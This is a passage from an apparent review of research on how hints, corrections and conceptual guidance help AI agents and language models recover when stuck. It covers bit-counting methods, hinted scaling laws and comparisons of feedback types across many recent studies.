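| Whole task | | about 7.9 | 1/240 |

According to the method, then, this agent would succeed alone about once in 240 runs.

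That figure is flawed because the method counted one bit for the first step and halved the estimate, even though the expert agreed with the model's top-ranked option and so contributed almost nothing. If a task has 20 steps and the expert picks the top-ranked option every time, the estimate is about one in a million, even though the agent needed no correction.

The idea resembles importance sampling, a standard way to study rare events. A researcher intervenes to make an event happen more often, then weights each occurrence by its true probability divided by its probability under the intervention. At a step where nearly any option would work, the weight should be close to 1. Best-of-N calculates the weight from the rank alone, and that weight can never exceed 1/2, even at such a step.

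Højmark and colleagues compared the estimates with real success rates on multi-step tasks, using GPT-4o and the older GPT-3.5-turbo for the easier ones. The estimates were consistently too low and correlated little with the real rates, so they couldn't be trusted to rank the tasks by difficulty. The method also takes a lot of the expert's time, because the expert has to read several options at every step, even though the whole three-step example comes to only about eight bits.

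Phuong and colleagues also proposed dividing a task into milestones. Researchers start the agent at each milestone, measure how often it reaches the next one, and multiply the rates to estimate how often it would complete the whole task. This too is a form of hinting, since the agent is given everything up to the milestone. Højmark and colleagues found the estimates accurate when they counted only runs that passed every milestone in order. When they counted any run with a correct final answer, as a user would, the real success rate fell outside the estimate's margin of error on seven of the ten tasks. The estimates were again too low, because the agents had found routes that the milestones left out.

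### Letting the model set the prices

In best-of-N, the number of bits in a hint depends only on rank. In *Priced Guidance*, Wen, Ma and Liang (2026) use the model's own probabilities instead. They tried to lead a model to the central idea of a research paper it had not seen. The model asks a multiple-choice question and assigns each answer a probability. A guide, which is another model with a summary of the paper, picks an answer. The pick counts as −log₂ *p* bits, where *p* is the probability the model gave to that answer, so an expected answer adds few bits and a surprising one adds many.

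In a simplified example, the target is ResNet, a well-known neural network design. The model's first question is which field the idea belongs to, and it assigns computer vision a probability of 0.30. The guide picks computer vision, which supplies 1.74 bits. Three answers, totaling 7.38 bits, lead the model to the idea.

If the model worked alone and answered its own questions at random, in line with its stated probabilities, it would retrace the guided path with probability 2^−*K*, where *K* is the total in bits. For 7.38 bits, this is about 1 in 167. Wen and colleagues prove that 2^−*K* is a lower bound on the model's chance of reaching the idea this way, and they don't treat it as an estimate. The true chance could be much higher, because other paths might also lead to the idea.

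On 87 papers from May to September 2026, the median amount of guidance needed was 69.9 bits for Fable 5.1, 70.4 for Opus 5 and 71.6 for GPT-6 Astra. A mixture that picks one of the three models at random lowered the median to 55.8 bits, because different papers were easy for different models. Changing the model can therefore replace some of the guidance, and so can better training. On an easier version of the test with 40 earlier papers, the median fell from 100.6 bits for GLM 5.2 to 53.4 for GLM 5.3, which has the same base model but different later training.

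If 70 bits of hints lead a model to a particular idea, its chance of reaching that idea unaided is at least about 1 in 10²¹. The model may also have other good ideas without help. The bit counts are upper limits, since a better set of questions could lower them. Language models wrote the summaries, gave the guidance and judged the results, so their errors affect the numbers.

Opus 5's successful runs needed an average of 72 bits of hinting. About 12 of these went on finding the research field and 44 on finding missing keywords, often ones that were not among the model's own guesses. An expert who knows the missing concept can type it in a few seconds, so a hint can be large in bits and still be quick to give.

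### Hinted scaling laws

Bits measure the help that leads to one success. To see how the chance of success rises with the amount of help, researchers have to try many amounts on many problems. Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) did this in *Hinted Scaling Laws* while trying to predict the test scores of large models. A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's performance from its size or the amount of computation used to train it. Developers fit the formula to small, cheap models and extend it to expensive ones. This fails on hard tests because the small models all score near zero, which leaves no trend to extend.

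Their solution was to give the models hints until even the small ones scored something, and then work back to the test without hints. They write the hint level as *H*, with *H* = 0 for the original test, and they raise it in three ways:

- Truncation shows the model the opening of a worked solution. At *H* = 0.3 it sees the first 30%.
- Masking shows the whole solution with randomly chosen words hidden. At *H* = 0.3 it sees 30% of the words, scattered from beginning to end.
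- Logit mixing brings in a stronger model as a teacher. Before a language model writes each token, it gives every candidate a score, called a logit. Logit mixing adds *H* times the teacher's scores to the model's own and draws the next token from the combined scores. As *H* grows, the teacher takes over.

A model that can see the final answer may copy it, so van Adrichem and colleagues removed the answers from the solutions used for truncation and masking. They checked 2,360 rewritten solutions to the harder problems and found six that still stated the answer.

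A series of models called Delphi attempted school maths problems. The largest Delphi model used 10²³ arithmetic operations in training, more than 30,000 times as many as the smallest. Four families of finished models, from the Qwen and Gemma lines, attempted problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions.

Accuracy rose smoothly with the hint level for every model, and larger models generally stayed ahead of smaller ones. Without hints, the Delphi models scored close to zero until training reached 10²² operations. When shown half the words of a solution, every model trained with at least 9 × 10¹⁸ operations scored above 7%.

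Two models that both fail a test can therefore need very different amounts of help. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried to rank seven models that each solved less than 1% of AIME problems alone. One attempt per problem, with a truncated solution as a hint, ranked the models about as accurately as five attempts without hints.

### Trading hints for scale

A single formula describes how accuracy depends on both the model and the hint:

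accuracy(*C*, *H*) = max(*F*, *L* + (*A* − *L*) × σ(β₁*C* + β₂*H* + β₃))

Here *C* is the model's scale, measured as the base-10 logarithm of either its training computation or its number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^−*z*) is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. *A* and *L* are the highest and lowest accuracies the curve approaches, and *F* is a floor that keeps the prediction flat for models too weak to make any progress. The three β coefficients set how quickly accuracy rises with scale and hints, and where the rise begins.

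Scale and hints enter the formula only through the sum β₁*C* + β₂*H* + β₃, so a larger hint can make up for a smaller model. If *C* falls by one unit, accuracy stays the same as long as *H* rises by β₁/β₂. On a graph of hint level against scale, the points of equal accuracy therefore form straight lines with slope −β₁/β₂.

For example, take the invented coefficients β₁ = 2, β₂ = 5 and β₃ = −45, with *F* = *L* = 0 and *A* = 1. A model trained with 10²² operations has *C* = 22.

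- With no hint, the sum is 44 + 0 − 45 = −1, and σ(−1) is about 27%.
- With *H* = 0.2, the sum is 44 + 1 − 45 = 0, and σ(0) is 50%.
- A larger model with no hint reaches the same 50% when 2*C* = 45, so *C* = 22.5.

Since 10^0.5 is about 3.2, showing the smaller model a fifth of the solution is worth 3.2 times as much training computation.

An exchange rate applies only to one family of models, one test and one way of hinting. Showing half of a solution's words, scattered throughout, gives different help from showing its first half, even though *H* is 0.5 for both. The straight lines are also approximate, and they fit worst near the floor. Even so, with six fitted numbers per family, the formula was off by an average of 3.1 percentage points for masking, 3.3 for truncation and 1.7 for logit mixing.

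### How well the forecasts worked

Van Adrichem and colleagues forecast a large model's score by fitting the formula to smaller models at all hint levels and then setting *H* to zero. Across the families and tests, the median error was 4.3 percentage points, compared with 21 for a standard scaling law.

The largest Delphi model solved 25.9% of the school maths problems. A forecast made with logit mixing, using only models with at most a thousandth of the largest model's training computation, came within 3 percentage points of that result. A standard law fitted to the same models was 13 points too low, and fitting it to models with up to a tenth of the computation only reduced the error to 12 points.

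The worst standard forecast, fitted to just two Qwen2.5 models, predicted that the largest model in the family would score nearly 100% on AIME. The true score was 12%, so the forecast was off by 88.2 points, compared with 3.0 for the average of the masking and truncation forecasts. This average beat the standard law in 17 of 19 comparisons. Each method was less dependable by itself on Delphi, where masking forecasts tended to be too low and truncation forecasts too high.

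Two other ways of making a test easier help explain why the hints worked. The first allowed more attempts, counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded, and treated each doubling of the attempts as one more unit of help. This generally gave better forecasts than the standard law but worse ones than the hints. The second gave the model the correct answer at random, with probability *H*. This gave terrible forecasts because every model that scores zero alone gets the same boost. Success after a bottom-out hint that states the final answer likewise doesn't show how close the agent was to solving the problem.

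Other hints help only to the extent that the model can build on them. Even when given the whole solution except the answer, Delphi models trained with fewer than 10²² operations scored at most 12% under truncation. A stronger model may therefore need fewer hints and benefit more from each one.

All of these tests required a single answer, with no tools or long trajectories. Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest extending the method to agents by replaying part of a successful run and letting the agent finish. The tests also require a correct, readable solution to every problem, which an expert advising on open research usually doesn't have.

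### Why the opening of a solution helps so little

Accuracy climbed steadily across all hint levels with masking, but with truncation it barely moved until most of the solution was visible. Van Adrichem and colleagues report the difference but don't explain it. A likely reason is that worked solutions tend to begin with the easy part, restating the problem, defining symbols and taking routine steps that the model could have taken alone. If the hard step comes two-thirds of the way through, a truncated hint that shows the first half doesn't include it. Masking reveals scattered words from every part of the solution, including the hard step, so each additional word has some chance of giving that step away.

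The same thing would happen to the agent on the grass. A written solution might read, "Take the wooden pickaxe. Walk to open ground. Dig down through the soil. Mine the stone." The agent already has its pickaxe and is already on open ground, so the first two steps don't help it. If it sees a random half of the words, it has about a seven in eight chance of seeing at least one of "dig", "down" and "soil".

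Fan and colleagues found openings much more useful. Of the problems the second model could solve only with a hint, 90% took no more than the first 25 episodes. But they revealed a model's working notes rather than a tidy solution. Each episode ends roughly where the model starts to check its work, so even an early one may contain the main approach or a complete attempt. They also recorded the shortest opening that worked, whereas the truncation curves show average accuracy at each length.

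An adviser who explains a solution from the beginning may use most of the message on steps the agent can already do. Starting with the step where the agent is stuck should work better.

### Hints written by people

Experts don't write hints by cutting words from a solution, though hints made that way are easy to measure. In *The Agent's First Day*, Fu, Mei and colleagues (2026) tested human-written hints in Trainee-Bench, a simulated office where the agent works as an intern. Some of the information the agent needs is in files or known only to simulated colleagues. The score is the share of a task's checkpoints that the agent passes, so unfinished work can earn credit.

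On a subset of hard tasks, increasingly strong hints raised GPT-4o's average score from 0.24 to 0.83. Letting the agent learn from its own earlier attempts over several rounds added only 0.04. This is a rough baseline for retrying, and it suggests that extra attempts explain little of the gain from hints.

Fu and colleagues describe two of the tasks in detail. In one, the agent chooses advertising channels to reach as many people as possible within a budget. In the other, it plans a team event.

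| Task | Help | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | None | 0.31 |
| Advertising | Correct population data | 0.62 |
| Advertising | Advice to treat it as a knapsack problem | 0.85 |
| Advertising | Both | 1.00 |
| Event | None | 0.17 |
| Event | Valid dates and all the data files | 0.72 |
| Event | Also which data to use, and how | 0.72 |
| Event | Also the full strategy | 0.72 |

In a knapsack problem, the goal is to choose the items with the greatest total value without exceeding a weight limit. Here the items are advertising channels and the limit is the budget. A conceptual hint of a few words, naming the problem, raised the agent's score by 0.54. Giving the agent the correct data, which completed part of its work, raised the score by 0.31.

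The value of each hint depended on what the agent already had. The data was worth 0.31 alone but only 0.15 once the agent knew which kind of problem it faced. On the event task, the agent could use only a third of the hints it received. The later hints revealed more and more of the strategy but didn't help, because by then the agent was failing at the calculations.

The smooth curves in the scaling experiments are averages over many problems and attempts. In both office tasks, the agent progressed in jumps, when a hint removed whatever was blocking it. A supervisor with one stuck agent is more likely to see a jump or no progress than a small, steady gain.

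GPT-4o dates from 2024 and completed only 3% of the hard tasks alone. A current agent might recognise the knapsack problem without help and get stuck somewhere else, or not at all. The people who wrote the hints also knew the solutions and could see which checkpoints the agent had missed.

Hints had a smaller and less certain effect in a test with newer models. In *PUZZLING-BENCH*, Sharma, Li and colleagues (2026) collected riddles, ciphers and logic puzzles from a website where people set problems for one another, sometimes with hints. The researchers ran two models on 255 puzzles, 40 of which had hints, and then ran them again with the hints removed.

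On the puzzles with hints, GPT-6.1 Sol solved 55.3% with the hints and 44.7% without them. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 50.0% with them and 35.0% without. Most of the difference came from puzzles with two or more hints, where removing the hints lowered GPT-6.1 Sol's solve rate by 23.5 points and Opus 5.5's by 26.3 points. Removing a single hint changed the results by at most 4.8 points.

These percentages come from very few puzzles. With hints, GPT-6.1 Sol solved four more of its 38 puzzles, and Opus 5.5 solved six more of its 40. The other 215 puzzles had no hints to remove, so both runs used identical prompts, and overall accuracy on them changed by at most 1.4 points. Even so, between 9 and 13 of those puzzles went from solved to unsolved by chance, and a similar number went the other way. At that rate, about two puzzles in a group of 40 would change in each direction by chance, so a net gain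 of four or six is encouraging but not conclusive.

The experiment also can't show that a second hint helps more than the first, because authors may add more hints to puzzles that are harder or less clear. GPT-6.1 Sol solved 78.5% of the puzzles that came without hints, well above its score on the hinted ones, so the two groups probably differed in difficulty.

The puzzle authors also wrote their hints for human readers, without seeing where a model had gone wrong. An expert who reads the trajectory could aim a hint at what is blocking the agent, which might make it more effective. But the puzzle authors and the people who wrote the simulated office's hints knew the answers. An expert who only suspects the answer could easily mislead the agent.

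## Concepts, questions and corrections compared

The four causes of a block suggest four remedies, but there is little evidence for matching remedy to cause. Most experiments compare different messages about the same mistake without identifying its cause. In principle, an agent that lacks a fact needs someone to state it, and an agent that lacks a strategy needs a concept. If the agent already knows what to do, a question may be enough to make it act. If it is fixated on a failed approach, it may need to be told that the approach has failed.

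### How users rescue a conversation

The largest body of evidence comes from ordinary chats. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied 249,834 conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from April and May 2026. About half contained friction, which is anything that slowed the user's progress, such as a vague request or a wrong answer. A language model labelled what the user did next and whether the friction was productive, meaning it led to clarification, refinement or learning.

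Conversations had a productive outcome 81.5% of the time when users challenged the model's reasoning, 80.3% when they asked for simpler output, and 76.8% when they corrected a factual error. Rewording the same request worked less well. After a change of wording, 19.8% of conversations had an unproductive outcome, compared with 40.4% when users removed an image and rephrased. Some outcomes were mixed, so the productive share after a change of wording was at most 80.2% and may have been much lower.

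Correcting a factual error is a direct correction. Challenging the model's reasoning can be a Socratic prompt, if the user asks about a step, or a direct correction, if the user says what is wrong with it. The label doesn't distinguish between the two.

These figures are correlations, because users chose how to respond. A user who can challenge a step of reasoning understands the problem well enough to see a flaw in that step, while one who rewords a request may not know what went wrong. The obstacles probably differed too, since being unable to use an image is a different problem from getting a date wrong. A fair comparison would randomly assign users a way to respond and include a group that simply asks again.

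The labels add to the uncertainty. Shao and colleagues checked their labelling instructions on ten conversations for each attribute. A Claude model agreed with the human labels 56% of the time at first, and the researchers revised the instructions until it agreed on the whole sample. Agreement on that sample doesn't show how well the model would label other conversations. A conversation could also count as productive because the user learned something, even if they didn't finish the task, and a model that wrongly gave in to a challenge might appear to be refining its answer.

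The sample also left out Claude Code and Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent products. The chats averaged 6.5 turns for trivial tasks and 12.4 for high-stakes ones, and users could read each reply as it arrived. A supervisor who returns to an agent after several hours, by contrast, has to find the mistake in a long trajectory before challenging it.

### The case for short corrections

The best evidence for direct corrections comes from an experiment that kept the mistake fixed and changed only the message. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) took good answers to hard questions, mostly about software and mathematics, and had Gemini 3 Flash plant one small error in each. In one example, an instruction to delete inactive users from a database became an instruction to delete all users. Gemini 3 Flash also wrote three messages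 about each error, each revealing less about it than the one before. Gemini 3 Flash and the smaller Qwen3-8B then tried to improve the faulty answers, with or without a message.

| Message | Errors fixed by Gemini 3 Flash | Errors fixed by Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| The answer is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What is wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

The first row is the retry baseline. Telling either model only that something was wrong gave about a third of the benefit of the full correction. Naming the problem gave the stronger model about two-thirds of that benefit and the smaller, weaker model about half. The smaller model could often use a fix that it couldn't work out from the diagnosis.

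Feedback from real users also raised the success rate on problems they had pointed out in conversations, from 70% to 89% for Gemini and from 26% to 53% for Qwen. These figures are less certain than those for the planted errors, because the model that judged the repairs agreed well with a human annotator on the planted errors but poorly on this part of the data.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also asked a model judge to compare Gemini's answers with and without feedback, using only the planted errors that Gemini fixed when it had feedback and missed when it didn't. The judge preferred the repaired answer just 54.6% of the time, which is a reason to be careful with model judges in general. A model that labels the results of expert advice, as in the study of Claude chats, may miss some of the cases where the advice mattered most.

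A planted error suits a short correction unusually well, because whoever planted it made one small change and knows how to reverse it. An adviser usually has to work out the fix. *FeedbackEval* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows how much knowing the fix matters. Five models tried to repair faulty programs with advice from another model, GPT-4o-mini, which was shown a correct version in some cases but not in others.

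| Feedback | Programs repaired |
|---|---|
| Advice from a model that sees the solution | 62.9% |
| Results of failed tests | 57.9% |
| "The code is wrong. Please fix it." | 53.1% |
| Automatic warnings about the code | 49.2% |
| Advice from a model that doesn't see the solution | 48.8% |

Advice from the same adviser raised the repair rate by 14 points more when the adviser could see the solution. Without the solution, its advice did worse than a message with no advice. Adding test results, code warnings and the bare message to the informed advice raised the repair rate only to 63.6%, so the informed advice alone accounted for nearly all of the gain.

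Lalonde, Keddache and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair*, repeated part of this experiment with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The bare message again beat simulated human advice, by 57.5% to 50.2% for GPT-4o and by 62.5% to 56.0% for Claude. Because they reused the original feedback, this confirms how models respond to those messages but is weak evidence about other advice. They also ran a small experiment in Java. Test results had been the most useful feedback in Python, but on 50 logical errors in Java they did no better than the bare message.

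GPT-4o-mini was also a weak adviser for several of the models. A human expert without the solution might do much better, because the expert may still know things the agent doesn't. But the results suggest that advisers who can see that something is wrong, and are only guessing at the reason, may do better to report the failure and leave out the guess.

A capable model can benefit from an explanation of an error in addition to its location. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), models found an error in their own reasoning, went back to that point and tried again. Passing on their notes about the error nearly doubled the gain for GPT-OSS, but smaller models struggled to use the notes. The models wrote these notes themselves, so an expert's explanation could have a different effect.

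Corrections have a less certain effect on longer work. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a simulated user gave agents feedback on web-development tasks they had failed. With this feedback, the share of tasks solved within two attempts rose from 21.8% to 24.5%. In categories where the simulated user never spoke, the same share fell by 3.2 points between the two runs through chance alone, so the 2.7-point gain is hard to distinguish from noise. One rescue had a large effect because the tasks in each project build on one another. After the agent recovered an early task, it solved eight more that depended on it.

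### The case for conceptual hints

To correct an agent, someone has to know the right step. An expert who recognises the type of problem can offer a concept much sooner. The best example is Fu and colleagues' simulated office, where naming the knapsack problem helped the agent more than giving it the correct data. The comparison covered only one old model on one task, but it tested both kinds of help where the agent was stuck in the same place.

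Failures of stronger coding agents suggest that they could use this kind of help. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) examined 12 bugs that had simple fixes but that none of the 19 agents had solved. The best agents found the right file every time, but in ten cases they misjudged where in the program's design the fix belonged or how far it should reach. For example, a plotting program doubled a figure's resolution when a user saved and reloaded it on certain Mac computers. The cause was in the code that saved the figure, and changing three lines would have fixed it. One agent instead changed four files of display code, which treated only the symptom.

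Telling these agents which file to open would have added little, since they had already found it. A hint such as "Fix what gets saved, not how it is displayed" might have helped, and an experienced programmer could write that without working out the three lines. This is only plausible, since nobody tried such a hint on these bugs.

Weaker agents more often need to be told where the error is. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) used a model to judge where failed repairs first went wrong. More than half of Nemotron-3 30B's failures came from not finding the right file. When the 550B version failed, it had usually found the right file and lines but did not write a working fix. As agents improve, pointing to the error may therefore become less useful relative to explaining what kind of change is needed.

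The idea also has to be close to where the model is stuck. *H²R* (2026) tested eight models on mathematical questions that each built on two earlier ones. On average, giving a model the answer to the first question raised its accuracy on the final question by 5.5 percentage points, while giving it the answer to the second raised it by 8.0. Working through both earlier questions helped more than having the correct answer to either one, even though the models' own solutions contained errors. These hints are intermediate results, not general concepts, but they show that the same amount of help can be worth more when the agent can use it in its next step.

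A conceptual hint can also do harm. In *MathAdv*, Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues (2026) gave models guidance in ordinary language on problems that required a formal, computer-checkable proof. The guidance helped general-purpose models but could make specialised proof-writing models perform worse. The model still has to turn the guidance into a formal proof, and a model trained mainly to write such proofs may be poor at that translation.

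The wrong concept can make a model do worse, because the model may abandon a good approach to use it. In *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025), researchers gave models the theorems that came up most often in a training set, whether or not they suited the problem. Receiving one or two of these theorems tended to lower the accuracy of weaker models. On one problem, o3-mini had begun with a sensible substitution, but after receiving an unrelated theorem about averages, it dropped the substitution and tried to force the theorem to fit.

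Adding procedural detail to general advice doesn't necessarily make it safer. In *Sanzaru*, Li, An and Du (2026) had teams of three agents defuse simulated bombs. One agent could see the bomb but couldn't hear, another had the manual but could only gesture, and the third could cut the wires but couldn't see. Beforehand, the researchers gave some teams general principles, such as considering what a teammate can perceive. Other teams got firmer instructions, and some got a "playbook" that named each agent's channels and prescribed an opening procedure.

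| Advice | Bombs defused | Ran out of time | Fatal mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 66 | 62 |
| General principles | 40.7% | 64 | 64 |
| Firmer instructions | 30.1% | 115 | 36 |
| Playbook | 20.8% | 134 | 37 |

The teams with a playbook made fewer fatal mistakes but often ran out of time while still setting up their signals. Li and colleagues can't tell whether the procedure was poor or whether teams work better with one they develop themselves. They tested only one model, GPT-5.6-Luna, and gave the advice before any team was stuck. The general principles didn't help either, so the experiment suggests caution about prescribing procedures but doesn't show that concepts work better.

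### Advice during an attempt and after it

The quality of a message also depends on how much of the attempt the adviser has seen. Teo, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Assistants Overassist* with INT-BENCH, a set of 1,500 problems in mathematics, code debugging and brain teasers. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, first attempted each problem, writing out its reasoning. A stronger model, acting as adviser, could interrupt this reasoning once with a message. The small model then continued from that point and gave a new answer.

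In the live condition, the adviser read the reasoning 50 characters at a time and decided after each piece whether to wait or step in. In the hindsight condition, it saw the whole attempt and learned whether the answer was right, then chose whether to send a message and where to insert it. Teo and colleagues used four advisers, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, and measured the benefit of their messages as

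net gain = share of messages that made a wrong answer right − share that made a right answer wrong

For live advice this was 25.5% − 5.4%, or a net gain of about 0.20.

| | Live | Hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts interrupted | 90% | 54% |
| Average point of interruption | 18% of the way through | 56% of the way through |
| Net gain per message | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Messages that spoiled a right answer | 5.4% | 1.2% |

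Each message helped more when the adviser had seen the whole attempt, but live advisers sent more messages, so their total effect was about the same. For every 100 problems, live advisers sent 90 messages that each added 0.20 correct answers on average, or roughly 18 in total. Advisers working in hindsight sent 54 messages that each added 0.30, or about 16 in total. An adviser with little time would still prefer hindsight, because it takes only three-fifths as many messages.

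Part of the difference comes from which attempts the advisers chose. Because they knew the verdict, they stepped in on fewer than 3% of the attempts that were going to succeed, so they had few chances to turn a right answer into a wrong one. We can't tell how much better the messages themselves were. Some of the gain may also come from retrying, since the small model reasoned again after each message and no condition let it continue from the same point without one.

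Teo and colleagues also made the small model answer immediately after a live message, with no further reasoning. In mathematics this reduced the gain, as we would expect if the model had to reason from the advice to reach the answer. On brain teasers the gain hardly changed, from 0.30 to 0.27, and on debugging it rose from 0.17 to 0.24. Apparently many of the messages contained the answer or something close to it, and on debugging problems more reasoning only gave the small model a chance to go wrong.

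The researchers also asked 50 people to advise the same small model on 30 brain teasers, half of them live and half in hindsight. Live human advisers interrupted 74% of attempts, on average about three-quarters of the way through. The model advisers interrupted 94% of attempts on these problems, about a quarter of the way through. Near-complete solutions made up about 22% of people's messages and 48% of the model advisers'. People sometimes just told the small model that its current path was wrong, which the model advisers never did.

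Teo and colleagues consider the models' habit a fault because it leaves a learner little to work out. That objection matters less to a supervisor who mainly wants the task finished. The comparison also classifies messages by how much they reveal, so it doesn't show that the human messages worked better. The participants were recruited from an online platform to advise on riddles, so experts helping agents in their own field might behave differently.

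The messages taught the small model nothing it could reuse. Given a record of the advice and then a new problem that needed the same skill, it did 2 points worse in mathematics, 4 points worse in debugging and 4 points better on brain teasers than it did with no record. None of these changes was significant. A record of the old problem without any advice had nearly the same effect. (Training on hints works differently, and *How Much Does the Hint Matter?* (2026) found the content of a critique largely dispensable there.)

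### Matching the help to the cause

*AdaTutor* (Ambati, Srivastava and Chaturvedi, 2026) came closest to testing whether the best help depends on the cause of the difficulty. A language model played students with assigned weaknesses. Some students lacked a piece of knowledge, some held a false belief, such as that "twice as many" means "two more", and some had both. A tutor model that knew the solution sent up to five messages per problem, all of the same kind, without revealing the final answer.

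| Kind of help | Maths word problems (GSM8K) | Simpler arithmetic (SVAMP) | Science (ScienceQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt, before any help | 4.3% | 8.5% | 14.4% |
| A question about the student's reasoning | 7.3% | 16.5% | 40.6% |
| A brief pointer to the relevant idea | 8.4% | 16.3% | 41.7% |
| A comparison of the wrong reasoning with the right | 23.0% | 18.8% | 54.0% |
| The next step, broken into smaller ones | 32.6% | 32.8% | 51.8% |
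| An explanation of the rule | 48.9% | 31.3% | 50.0% |
| A worked example of a similar problem | 66.4% | 79.9% | 48.7% |

Worked examples were best on both sets of maths problems, and comparing wrong reasoning with right was best in science, whether the student had a gap in knowledge, a false belief or both. The subject mattered more than the cause of the student's difficulty, the opposite of what the simple rule predicts.

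The table probably understates how useful questions are. The simulator keeps a record of what each student knows and tells the model to answer accordingly. A question adds no knowledge, so it can do little for a student who isn't allowed to know the answer. A real agent may have the knowledge but fail to use it, and a question should help most in that case. Questions seem to do better in science, but those problems were multiple choice, so five more tries would help a student who was guessing.

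The ranking also depends on which model writes the messages. In a smaller experiment on maths problems, Ambati and colleagues used the more capable GPT-4.1-mini as the tutor. Breaking up the next step and comparing the two lines of reasoning tied for first, and worked examples were no longer in the top two.

Changing the kind of help during the conversation worked better than any fixed kind. A tutor trained to do this reached 72.7%, 82.5% and 64.1% on the three sets. On the harder maths problems, it opened with a worked example about 80% of the time, but by the fifth message it gave one only 36% of the time and compared wrong and right reasoning almost as often. The tutor model needed training to choose well, because when the researchers only asked it to pick the most suitable kind, it reached 18.1% on those problems, far below its score when it always gave a worked example.

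When an agent is stuck because it lacks a fact, supplying the fact helps. In *Memphis* (2026), an agent runs a simulated project to make lamps. It completed an average of 1.0 lamp per trial without hints and 9.2 when its instructions included facts that another agent had learned from a real attempt, such as where to buy parts and who could wire them. Part of the benefit came from better judgement. Without the hint, the agent rejected suitable folding stands because it compared their price with that of an electrical part instead of with its budget. The experiment doesn't show that stating the facts beats other kinds of help, since no trial used a question or a general strategy instead.

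There is even less evidence of this kind on the knowing-doing gap. No study seems to have directly compared a question, a concept and a correction on agents that can state the right action but don't take it. Gick and Holyoak's pointer to a memorised story helped people who had the knowledge but weren't using it, and the same approach may work on agents.

There is no such test for fixation either. Yang and colleagues' reminders often made coding agents change course without repairing more bugs, and Xiao and Yu's experiment suggests that a record of dead ends can hold an agent back. A fresh start might therefore work better than any kind of hint. Advisers may also be slow to send the right message. A fixated agent needs a comment on how it is working, but the feedback that chat assistant users described in interviews for *Feedback by Design* (2026) was almost entirely about particular outputs.

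Agents are easier to test this way than people, who can't be copied. A researcher can stop an agent at an impasse, find out whether it knows the missing fact, and make identical copies of its trajectory. One copy could get a question, another a concept, another a correction, and another no message, while a fresh agent starts over.

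## When good advice is ignored and bad advice is followed

An agent may ignore even the right kind of hint. A model can read a correct explanation of its mistake and make the mistake again, and it can also drop a correct answer because someone suggested a wrong one.

### Correct advice that changes nothing

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, gave close to ideal help to five models, including two versions of Claude 3.7, on nine sets of tasks. When a model answered a question wrongly, GPT-4.1 mini explained the error without revealing the answer. To do this, GPT-4.1 mini was given the correct answer and sometimes a full solution. The model being tested then tried again, with access to its earlier attempts and all the feedback, for up to ten rounds.

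Accuracy rose quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off. Jiang and colleagues compared it with the accuracy a model would reach if it used all the feedback, adjusted for faulty feedback. Even the best models finished 3–8% below this ceiling on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and 15–25% below it on AIME, the mathematics competition. Another model classified the errors that Claude 3.7 still made after ten rounds, and its labels matched human labels 96% of the time. Across four sets of tasks, it attributed between 63% and 100% of these errors to a failure to use clear, accurate feedback. The 100% figure is for AIME and rests on few cases because that set has only 30 problems.

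Jiang and colleagues tested several explanations for why models ignore good advice and found no support for any of them. Models were no more likely to ignore it when they had been confident in their first answer, when the question was about something well known, or when the problem took more steps. Different models also got stuck on different questions.

Repetition is probably part of the problem. On multiple-choice questions, models often returned to the same one or two options after learning that these were wrong. Making the models' choices more random did little by itself, but combining this with discarding any answer a model had already given improved the results of two Llama 4 models. Both still stayed below the ceiling.

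No study seems to have repeated the experiment on current models, and the nearest evidence is mixed. In *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-5-Thinking solved 68% of a set of puzzles when it received feedback with suggestions. With a different style of prompt, its success fell steadily as the feedback became more informative. Gemini 2.5 Pro did as well when the researchers saved its progress and simply prompted it again.

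### Starting again with a summary

If models tend to return to their old answers, removing those answers from the context may help. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) measured how a recorded failure affects six small models with at most 1.7 billion parameters. The models chose among four actions, one of which was bound to fail. The probability of choosing that action rose from 0.06 before it was tried to 0.54 once the record contained the action and its error message. Most of this effect came from having the action's exact text in the record, whatever outcome was recorded beside it. An instruction not to repeat the action didn't help, but replacing the action's text with a description of the failure removed 76% of the effect.

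Deleting the record of the failure and trying again produced the most repetition. A model that always takes its most likely action will repeat that action if given the same input. A fresh start therefore needs to include something new, such as a hint or a short account of what went wrong.

For larger models, the best evidence comes from *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025), which split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one per turn. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, average performance was 39% lower than when the model got the whole instruction at once. Models tended to guess the missing details, answer too early and build on that answer.

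Laban and colleagues also tried recombining the pieces in two ways, by having the user restate them all at the end of the conversation and by starting a new conversation with the full list.

| How the model got the instruction | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, then all pieces restated | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| All pieces listed in a new conversation | 84.4 | 90.9 |

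The last two rows contain the same information, so the difference of 14 to 18 points comes from the old conversation still in the model's context. A fresh start with a summary can therefore work better than another hint. Laban and colleagues advise users to ask a lost model, "Please consolidate everything I've told you so far," and take the result to a new conversation.

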